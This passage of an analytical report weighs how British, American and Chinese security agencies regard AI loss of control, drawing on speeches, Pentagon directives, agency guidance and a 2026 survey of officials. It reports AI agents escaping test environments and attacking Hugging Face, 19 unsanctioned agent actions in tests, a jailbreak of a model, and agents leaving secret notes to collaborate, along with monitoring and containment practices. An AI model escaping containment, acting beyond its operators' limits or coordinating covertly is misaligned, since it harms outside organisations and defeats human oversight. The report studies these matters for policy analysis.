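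Whereas Gabbard had set her personal views aside, McCallum spoke in the first person and put his own reputation behind the warning. His staff probably drafted the speech, and other departments may have seen it, but he could have cut the nine sentences, which no law or format required. They are therefore good evidence of what he and his closest colleagues believed, though weaker evidence about the rest of MI5.

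The warning also served MI5's interests to some extent, because a new kind of threat can justify new staff and powers. But MI5 relies on AI in its investigations, so it has a reason not to alarm the public about the technology.

In December, two months after McCallum's speech, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". A House of Lords Library briefing quotes this answer. The briefing was prepared for a debate in January 2026, in which Lord Fairfax quoted McCallum's warning and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. Narayan attributed the serious concern to experts and committed the government only to paying attention. Read alone, his answer makes the British government seem less worried than McCallum's speech does.

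### The British warnings of 2026

McCallum went further in his next annual speech, on October 13, 2026. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that humanity has no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". The misuse that worried him most was the development of biological weapons, but according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he also described AI as a risk in itself. In *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, Khanna (2026) reports that he cited his 30 years of assessing threats and added, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation".

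McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which draws on specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. He wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities". An office with a task and staff would normally score at least 3, but the center's published task is to assess AI threats in general, and it could spend nearly all its time on terrorists and hackers. It is more likely to cover loss of control because the AI Security Institute, which studies the subject, is involved.

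The center may also make British views harder for outsiders to discern. Constantin reports that McCallum wants the center to give the government "a single version of the truth", because departments might otherwise offer competing views. That is sensible for ministers, but it makes a disagreement between MI5 and, say, the Ministry of Defence less likely to appear in public texts.

Specialists in other threats can easily take such a speech as a warning about misuse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, the extremism expert Farah Pandith praised McCallum for recognizing the AI threat, which she described as the power of AI "in the hands of bad actors".

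On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke at the Doha Forum. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* led with her warning of "potentially catastrophic risks". Most of the dangers she said MI6 was monitoring were misuse, such as "rogue actors" (here meaning people, not AI systems) developing chemical or biological weapons. But she also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, "imminent", and said AI must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control" it, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* By saying "imminent", she made a claim about timing, which McCallum had avoided in 2025 and ODNI did not make about loss of control.

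Metreweli's speech was also partly diplomacy. She said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), citing Sky News, reports that she also called for crisis hotlines with China, as RAND's players had. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned that same week that AI might advance beyond human control. A reader shouldn't count her speech and his warning as independent evidence, since the head of MI6 is unlikely to contradict the prime minister on such a subject.

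### Loss of control in British documents

British civilian officials had been writing about loss of control for years before McCallum spoke. The National AI Strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

In October 2023, before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government published several papers on frontier AI. The science department's discussion paper covered loss of control in its own section, separate from misuse. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The House of Lords Library cites it for the argument that AI might threaten humanity's existence if it gained control of weapons or financial systems, and for the uncertainty of that danger. The government published these papers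 to inform a discussion, and they assigned no office a task, so they reach level 2.

The summit's Bletchley declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China signed it too, so it can't show that Britain was more worried than they were.

The summit also produced the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests models for behavior that could lead to loss of control. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people check actions that a monitoring system has flagged. Another funds alignment research. A separate unit in the science department coordinates work on AI risks, including loss of control. The government also commissioned the RAND study by Somani and colleagues on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies. This work is at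 level 4, with staff and money for the specific danger, but the institute belongs to the science department, not the national security establishment.

Britain's general security documents contain much less about AI loss of control. The National Risk Register is the Cabinet Office's public list of emergencies the country should prepare for. The 2023 edition put AI among the "chronic" risks, which develop slowly, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. The January 2025 edition concentrates on sudden emergencies and has no separate entry for an AI system that escapes control. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which three outside reviewers led for the government, treats AI mainly as something the armed forces should adopt faster.

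| British text or office | Body responsible | Highest level on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy (2021) | Civilian departments | 2 |
| Frontier AI papers (2023) | Science department, Government Office for Science | 2 |
| AI Security Institute | Science department | 4 |
| National Risk Register (2025) | Cabinet Office | No separate entry |
| Strategic Defence Review (2025) | Outside reviewers, for the government | 1 at most |
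| McCallum's speech (2025) | MI5 | 2 |
| AI Threat Assessment Centre (2026) | MI5 | 3, if its task includes loss of control |
| Metreweli's speech (2026) | MI6 | 2 |

Defense texts still contained little about AI loss of control after McCallum's warnings. In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) lists the threats he reads about at his desk. The list includes a rise in "AI driven offensive cyber-attacks" but not AI systems that act on their own. A list near the start of a speech can't prove that military intelligence ignores the subject, but it fits a pattern in which British defense officials, like American ones, write about AI mostly as a weapon or a tool.

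### Chinese texts and the bodies that wrote them

Chinese official texts on AI are easy to misread in translation. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a sentence about "AI safety" may be about hackers. *Kekong* means "controllable", but the common phrase *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable") means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi Jinping used *kekong* in both senses at a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. He called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and for China to build independent and controllable AI hardware and software.

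The most explicit text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. China's computer emergency response center and its cybersecurity standards committee issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Like the 2024 edition, the framework raises the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second edition added a principle on preventing loss of control that mentions human survival. This clearly reaches level 2, but the framework is only guidance and gives no office a deadline.

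Even here, readers should check each use of the term, because the framework also applies *shikong*, "loss of control", to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That passage describes a misuse risk, in which people get hold of the knowledge.

The national emergency response plan, issued in February 2025, carries more authority because it came from the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. It lists AI safety among the dangers officials should prepare for, along with others such as pandemics and cyberattacks. But the reference is brief and uses *anquan*, so it could cover an attack on an AI system as easily as an AI system that resists its operators. The reference would count as a tasking on loss of control only if a more detailed plan named that danger.

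China's foreign ministry is part of the national security establishment, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. This is a level 1 statement in a document addressed to foreign governments.

Military writing is the closest Chinese equivalent to the American and British defense texts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of their authors doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. This doubt is closer to a fear that AI will malfunction than a fear that it will escape human control. The articles give their authors' opinions, which Chinese military leaders may not share.

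### Conviction, diplomacy or imitation?

Some analysts think the Chinese warnings are sincere. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about advanced AI had spread among leading Chinese scientists and was beginning to reach policy. The emergency plan partly supports this view, because its main readers are Chinese officials, and the party doesn't need to convince them that it is responsible. The party is also so attached to political power that it has an obvious reason to fear a technology that might escape its control.

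There is also a good case that the framework serves diplomatic aims. It came out in English as well as Chinese, two months after Beijing proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Talk of shared dangers helps China present itself as a responsible power. It could also encourage limits on American companies, whose models are more advanced.

Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of insincerity. Some readers could suspect the Chinese framework of imitation, since Western researchers had written about AI systems that copy themselves and seek power long before it was published. But McCallum's phrase about systems that evade "human oversight and control" closely resembles the clause in Biden's 2023 order about "the evasion of human control or oversight", and few people would conclude that MI5 didn't mean it. What an author does with borrowed language is more revealing. The framework's second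 edition expanded on the subject instead of repeating the first edition's sentence or dropping it.

The general phrases deserve much less weight. Jones told his Cambridge audience that in the early 1980s Soviet intelligence officers in London counted the lights on late at the Ministry of Defence, believing that more lights meant a greater chance of an attack. He doubted that this was ever a good indicator, and he now often works late there himself. Counting the word "controllable" in Chinese documents has the same flaw. If 80% of worried ministries and 70% of unworried ones would use the word, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, and a reader who put the chance that a ministry was worried at 50% should raise it only to 53% after seeing the word.

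The framework's explicit passages are better evidence than that. They suggest that some civilian regulators and their technical advisers consider loss of control possible, whatever diplomatic use Beijing makes of the text. They reveal little about the views of the Chinese military or the Ministry of State Security.

### What the comparison can settle

MI5's openness makes it less likely that American officials write so little about loss of control because the subject is too secret. British and American agencies share a great deal of intelligence and have similar reasons to protect it. Suppose McCallum had a 10% chance of raising the subject in public if it were too secret for American agencies to discuss, and a 40% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio of 0.25 would lower the probability of the secrecy explanation from 50% to 20%. Particular incidents and test results may still be secret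 in both countries.

Much of the remaining gap comes from comparing speeches with written documents. McCallum's speech is far more explicit than ODNI's two sentences, but Gabbard's spoken remark about machines that act autonomously is nearly as explicit as his. The British risk register is even less explicit than ODNI's assessment. In both countries, intelligence chiefs' spoken remarks have been more explicit than the main written lists of threats.

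The agencies' mandates also explain some of the difference. MI5 protects Britain from threats at home, while ODNI concentrates on foreign threats and on the coming year. The FBI, which handles counterterrorism and counterintelligence inside the United States, would be a fairer match for MI5.

The closest comparison so far is between MI6 and the CIA, which both collect intelligence abroad. On the day Metreweli spoke in Doha, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded at a defense forum in California. Gulf News quotes him as saying that AI is "like any technology" and that people need to make sure it is "properly directed for the right things". Differences in secrecy or mandate don't easily explain why he sounded so much less worried in public. Politics might explain it, because Ratcliffe used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Metreweli's warning matched her prime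 minister's. They may also disagree about the danger, and two speeches aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

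## Checking the words against orders, budgets and restrictions

Metreweli and Ratcliffe gave up nothing by making their speeches, so evidence for the upper levels of commitment has to come from what officials ordered, paid for and restricted. A reader also has to check the motive for those actions, because a government can take drastic action over AI for reasons unrelated to loss of control, as the United States probably did in June 2026.

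An office is usually easier to trace than a phrase. Few budgets will contain the words "loss of control", but an office that tests whether AI agents obey a command to stop needs a director, staff and money. A reader can look for the office in the order that created it, then in the department's budget request, and finally in its reports to Congress.

### The Pentagon and "imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum dated January 9. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and, under the heading "Speed Wins", to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

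Hegseth did not define "alignment", which could mean two things here. In AI research, it is the opposite of misalignment. In office jargon, it means that everyone concerned agrees on a plan, in which case he was telling officials not to wait for each other. He used related words twice more in the memorandum, both times about policies that should match, which fits the office meaning. The AI meaning is still more likely, because the sentence comes straight after remarks on how fast the military adopts AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, also takes it to be about AI systems.

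If so, the sentence is unusually informative. Most official texts don't rank misalignment against other dangers, but Hegseth ranked it below slowness. He also conceded that it carries risks, which barely reaches level 2. He may still take those risks seriously, since someone who did could write the same sentence if he greatly feared a Chinese lead. But a leader who expected a catastrophic loss of control within ten years would be less likely to sign it. If 10% of such leaders would sign, against 30% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 0.33, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 25%. That estimate applies to Hegseth and his close advisers, not the department's three million staff.

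His orders are nearly all about speed. He gave each military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to choose at least three projects modeled on seven lead projects. One of the seven develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

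Hegseth restricted which models the department may buy because he was worried about suppliers. He wanted models without "ideological 'tuning'" or usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In the unclassified text, he told no office to test whether a system pursues unintended aims or obeys a command to stop, though the memorandum's classified annex might include such an order.

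The strategy therefore reaches level 4 on adopting AI, but barely level 2 on alignment. The Decoder reported that GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models, had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. The Decoder also found the trade-off between speed and alignment in a Navy strategy. The Navy's version adds little evidence, because Hegseth had ordered officials to bring the department's AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

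### Autonomous weapons and the steering committee

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Designers must reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack, whether from a software error, enemy interference or a confused operator.

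The directive is mostly about unreliable weapons. It would also cover a weapon with aims of its own, but it gives nobody the specific job of looking for such aims. Because it covers only weapons, an AI agent that plans operations or sorts intelligence could escape its operators' control without breaching the directive.

Trump's 90-day deadline in NSPM-11 for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026. In any revision, a reader should check whether the senior reviews remain and whether testers must find out if a system hides its actions or resists deactivation. Because the directive is a department policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. If officials routinely waive a strict rule, the rule is weaker evidence of concern than its wording suggests.

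The steering committee is more relevant to loss of control. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the main requirements. The Secretary of Defense had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. According to Lawfare, its senior defense officials must forecast how AI will develop, assess how far adversaries will get, and write policies for reducing risk. ETO, the research group that runs the database, notes that these policies must cover systems approaching artificial general intelligence.

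That is a level 3 tasking, but it came from Congress. In a bill before the U.S. Congress (2025), Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April deadline. The close match suggests that the idea came from a legislator, so the committee's existence is poor evidence of what Pentagon officials believe. Its work could be much better evidence, because Congress left the officials room to decide what "risk mitigation" covers. They might take it to mean protecting models from Chinese spies, or they might include a plan for an AI system that resists shutdown.

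The same defense act created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists the team's subjects as performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems. LawAI counts the team and the steering committee among the act's most notable AI provisions. The team could test for misalignment as part of assessing performance, but its listed subjects fit ordinary unreliability better.

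| | Assigned | Funded | Delivered or due | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Seven lead projects, first demonstrations within six months | Existing programs, a 2025 budget law and a reserve; no total given | GenAI.mil in wide use by June 2026 | Falling behind |
| Directive 3000.09 | An update within 90 days | No amount given | Due September 3, 2026 | Unreliable weapons, human judgment |
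| Steering committee | Forecasts and risk policies for advanced AI | Depends on separate appropriations | Report due January 31, 2027 | Advanced AI and rivals' progress |
| Model assessment team | Common framework for testing models | Depends on separate appropriations | Major systems by 2028 | Performance and security |

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government ordered Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, three days after it had launched Fable 5 to the public. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's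 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The restrictions did not last long. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. Four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department ended the controls on both models.

Whether this was a level 5 action depends on the motive. It looks like one at first because the administration took an American company's best products away from their users for 18 days, even though it wanted American AI to dominate the world market.

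The best account of the government's security concern comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which says the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On this account, the government feared that people would misuse the model for hacking.

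Anthropic had an interest in making the government's evidence look weak, and it was partly guessing. But the terms of the order support its account of the motive. Officials based the restrictions on nationality, which makes sense if they were worried that foreign hackers or spies might exploit the model. Such restrictions would do little about a model that might act against its operators, because it would be just as dangerous when Americans used it. Officials who feared that would have restricted what Anthropic itself could do with the model, at least until the model had passed further tests.

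The suspension may also have had a political motive. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. An administration already in dispute with a supplier might act on weaker evidence than it would otherwise demand. Neither motive would make the suspension a sign of concern about rogue AI.

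The episode does show that the government can get a model withdrawn within hours when it wants to, which makes its response to the incidents of the next two months more interesting.

### Models that went beyond their limits

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers call this the first real case of loss of control. Two weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during its tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the tests as permissive and says they involved real external systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) says some of those affected were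 "real people and organizations". Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had left test environments.

These incidents settle the earlier question of whether "rogue" suited the OpenAI case. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company investigated the case and attributed it to a systemic failure of both alignment and security. OpenAI also used the phrase "an ecosystem of misalignment" in a section heading of *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models therefore did more than malfunction, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. On the three-degree scale it would probably count as a deviation, unless the losses turned out to exceed $1.4 billion.

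*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training again in September because agents had escaped despite the improvements it made after the July attack. Delaying a product in a fierce commercial race is a real sacrifice, and the reason was clearly control of the AI, so the pause would be level 5 if an agency had done it. As it is, the pause shows what OpenAI's managers feared, and it left the government with less need to intervene.

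### What the security agencies did next

Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment two days after the disclosure. That is very weak evidence of anything, because the bureau often declines to comment whether or not it is investigating.

The main published response is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, released on October 16, 2026 by the NSA, CISA and the part of NIST that tests frontier models. Its ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. "Super intelligence" in the title is just the administration's term for AI.

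The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set on the task or measures meant to keep humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take it. This excludes hackers, spies and terrorists and leaves the AI system itself as the source of danger, whether through misaligned aims or malfunction. The definition is much clearer than the "evasion of human control" in Biden's 2023 order, and clearer than anything in the American threat assessments.

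Several recommendations fit the definition. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports recommendations that companies write policies on when to shut down a model or test, and search for signs that agents are leaving notes to collaborate in secret. Companies should also avoid relying solely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, be more open to outside auditors, and involve their executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

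The NSA's role is the most significant part. In NSM-25, Biden left tests for autonomy to a civilian institute and gave the NSA only work on misuse. According to Lawfare, the agency's AI Security Center (presumably the forerunner of the center that co-wrote the practices) later had the task of protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Advice on agents that act without instructions goes beyond that task, so somebody at the NSA probably thought the subject was worth addressing.

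Still, the practices reach only level 2, because they are voluntary advice to companies and don't give a government office a job with a deadline. The agencies ask companies to notify the government of incidents. A rule that required them to do so and named an office to investigate the reports would be a tasking.

Two days before the agencies published the practices, Rounds and Senator Maria Cantwell urged the administration to go further and test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape from test environments. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes their letter as a call for mandatory standards. The letter can't have prompted the practices, since three agencies would hardly clear such a text in two days, but earlier pressure from Congress may have helped.

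On May 1, well before the Hugging Face attack, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and cyber agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes a passage that advises organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The passage is about unreliable agents and does not suggest that an agent might work around its operators. The October definition is much more specific, which suggests that the summer's incidents changed what officials thought worth writing down. Documents from before July 2026 may therefore understate officials' present concern.

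The May advice also makes it hard to say what "the Pentagon" believes. The NSA is part of the Department of War, and it told organizations to put containment ahead of efficiency less than four months after Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since Hegseth was addressing the armed forces and the NSA was advising other organizations too. But quoting only one of them would give a misleading picture of the department.

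### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an intelligence report prepared with AI had nearly led American forces to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes a plan to intercept and board the vessel, which some retellings present as a near-attack, though one of CNN's four anonymous sources did say the false report "almost started a war".

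The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes an incident that began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly identified components for nuclear weapons in the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

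This was overreliance rather than misalignment. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot had aims of its own or went beyond the analyst's request, and people could stop the operation as soon as they spotted the error. It would therefore be wrong to count it as a second escape alongside the Hugging Face attack. It still matters for loss of control, because an analyst who accepts a chatbot's mistake without checking would also accept a deliberate falsehood from a misaligned system, and the report would look the same.

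CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. If the Pentagon now writes such guidelines, they will be good evidence of concern about unreliable AI. They will be much weaker evidence of concern about rogue AI, unless officials also require checks designed for a system that is trying to mislead its users.

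### Why inaction is weak evidence of disbelief

In June, when people might have misused a model, the government forced its withdrawal within hours. Three agencies published voluntary advice in October, almost three months after models had attacked real organizations without instructions to do so. The contrast is some evidence that officials do not fear rogue AI, but a worried agency might have failed to do more for at least three reasons.

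The American military may have had more urgent work. It fought a war with Iran in 2026, and Hegseth had told it that adopting AI quickly was also urgent. Its officials could have believed that loss of control was a danger and still spent their time on other problems.

The government may have lacked the legal power to act. The June directive used export controls, which govern foreigners' access and do not obviously apply to an American company whose own test went wrong. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were still debating in October whether the main federal hacking law, consumer protection rules or a new statute could hold companies liable for what their agents do. Under Executive Order 14409, companies submit models for testing voluntarily. Anthropic objected to the June directive but argued that the government should be able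 to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

It may also not have known what would work. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down infected systems but had no plan for doing so. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because people can't read that much data. The agencies advised against relying on AI alone, but they expected new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices.

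Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a worried agency has a 50% chance of overcoming each of these three obstacles, independently of the others. It would then take drastic action only 12.5% of the time. If an unworried agency would do so 2% of the time, perhaps for show, then inaction has a likelihood ratio of 0.875 divided by 0.98, or about 0.89. A reader who initially put the chance that the agency was worried at 50% would lower it only to 47%.

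An agency's inaction is stronger evidence that it isn't worried when fewer obstacles prevent it from acting. If Congress gave agencies clear powers and researchers found a reliable remedy, competing priorities would be the only remaining obstacle, and a worried agency would act half the time. Inaction would then lower the estimated probability that the agency is worried from 50% to about 34%. To interpret an agency's inaction, a reader therefore first needs to know what the agency could have done.

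The third obstacle may already be smaller than it looks. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security controls and policy choices can largely contain AI agents. If officials agree, they may think the danger requires only modest measures, such as better test environments, and they could take loss of control seriously without doing anything dramatic about it.

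### Why action on cyber risk is weak evidence of belief

The opposite mistake is to treat every measure against AI-driven hacking as a sign that officials fear rogue AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, December 3, 2026) describes the agency's new advice for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure facing more AI-driven attacks. CISA's job is to help defend computer systems, so it would give such advice even if every AI agent involved were working for a criminal, although "containment" and "agentic" also sound like words from a report on escaped AI. If 98% of agencies that feared rogue AI would issue this advice, and 95% of those that didn't would issue it too, then a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that CISA feared rogue AI should raise that to about 51%.

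One test of a measure is whether it would still be worth taking if every AI agent did exactly what some person wanted. Patching software and isolating infected machines would be, so neither reveals much about officials' views on rogue AI. The October practices include looking for secret notes between a company's own agents and doubting an AI system that monitors another. Companies would have much less reason to do either if they thought only human attackers could turn those systems against them. Those two recommendations are better evidence of what officials believe than the whole of Executive Order 14409, although making them took the agencies almost no money or effort.

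## Checking the reading against surveys of officials

The most direct way to learn what officials think about AI loss of control is to ask them privately. The Institute for Security and Technology did this in 2026, and 87% of the people who answered saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That year's American threat assessment had only two sentences on control and gave little indication that this view was so common.

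A survey avoids many of the problems with official texts, because no other office edits the answers and respondents don't have to worry about how the president will react. But the people who answer may not be typical, and they may not all understand a question the same way.

### Who answered

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that the institute sent 350 invitations and that 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most answered online, and 16 in interviews. The institute offered each of them $150 and kept their answers confidential.

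Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Many had worked in more than one of these. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals, but also some people whose government experience was in Congress, which is not part of the national security establishment.

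Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so their answers are cheap talk in Jervis's sense. But respondents had little reason to bluff, since nobody outside the project would know who had said what.

### What they said about losing control

The report does not reproduce the questionnaire, so readers can't check how the questions on loss of control were worded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the main one as asking for the probability that "AI operates outside human control within ten years". The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes it as asking about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Only the first description includes a loss of control that people could reverse, so what the answers mean depends on which wording respondents saw.

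| Subject of the question | People answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Up to 111 | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| An AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | Up to 111 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| AI-driven human extinction within 50 years | Up to 111 | Most respondents said less than 1% |
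| Whether operators could get back control of a cyber AI system that went beyond its intended scope | 42, mostly cybersecurity experts | None highly confident; 28% somewhat confident; 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% not confident or thought it may be impossible |

On ODNI's scale of probability terms, 33% is "unlikely". An intelligence analyst who held the median view could therefore truthfully write that AI is unlikely to operate outside human control in the next decade, which many readers would find reassuring. A forecast for the coming year would sound even milder, because a constant risk adding up to 33% over ten years is about 4% a year, which ODNI calls "remote". Most respondents did not expect AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains until the 2030s, so they may well have put the first year's risk even lower.

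The survey also bears on the earlier example hypothesis that most senior officials think loss of control is likely within ten years. At least half of this group did not think it likely, giving it a probability of 33% or less, but they did consider it possible and far from negligible.

The institute has sometimes described its own result inaccurately. In its press release, it wrote that "33% expected that scenario to occur", treating the median probability as the share of respondents. The published figures show only that between 25% and 50% of respondents gave a probability above one half. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33% does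 not support. DiMolfetta's headline, that dozens of officials see at least a 10% chance, is closer to the data but omits the ten-year period.

### Why people who fear loss of control write about misuse

The institute's most useful question for reading documents asked respondents to rank the top three threats that AI poses to American national security. Among respondents, 72% chose adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% chose automated disinformation. Of the four leading answers, the closest to loss of control was humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which 39% chose.

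Since 72% of respondents put misuse in their top three and 87% gave loss of control a chance of 10% or more, many must have done both. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% did (72 + 87 − 100), which is at least 82% of those who put misuse in their top three.

A text that discusses only misuse doesn't show that its authors dismiss loss of control. Homeland Security's list of five AI problems and the State Department's 2024 calls for bids discuss only misuse, but people who privately gave loss of control a 10% chance could easily have written them.

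The survey also puts a rough limit on how much a text that discusses only misuse should change a reader's mind about its author's view of loss of control. At least 68% of the respondents who gave loss of control a 10% chance or more put misuse in their top three. Even if all the other respondents did too, the likelihood ratio would be 0.68, and a reader who started at 50% would move to about 40%. This calculation treats ranking misuse highly as equivalent to writing about nothing else. An author with room for several threats might be expected to mention loss of control, so a long document that never mentions it is stronger evidence than a short one.

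The gap between what people believe and what they rank highly also appears for threats other than loss of control. In the same survey, 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% put this among their top three threats. The form of the question also matters when surveying AI researchers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That figure doesn't show how likely the other 97% think that outcome is.

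The answers on speed and safety help interpret Defense Secretary Hegseth's remark that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. When asked to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. By the same arithmetic, more than half of those who leaned toward speed must also have put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more. So, at least among these respondents, people can prefer speed and still take the danger seriously.

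### How many people the 61% represents

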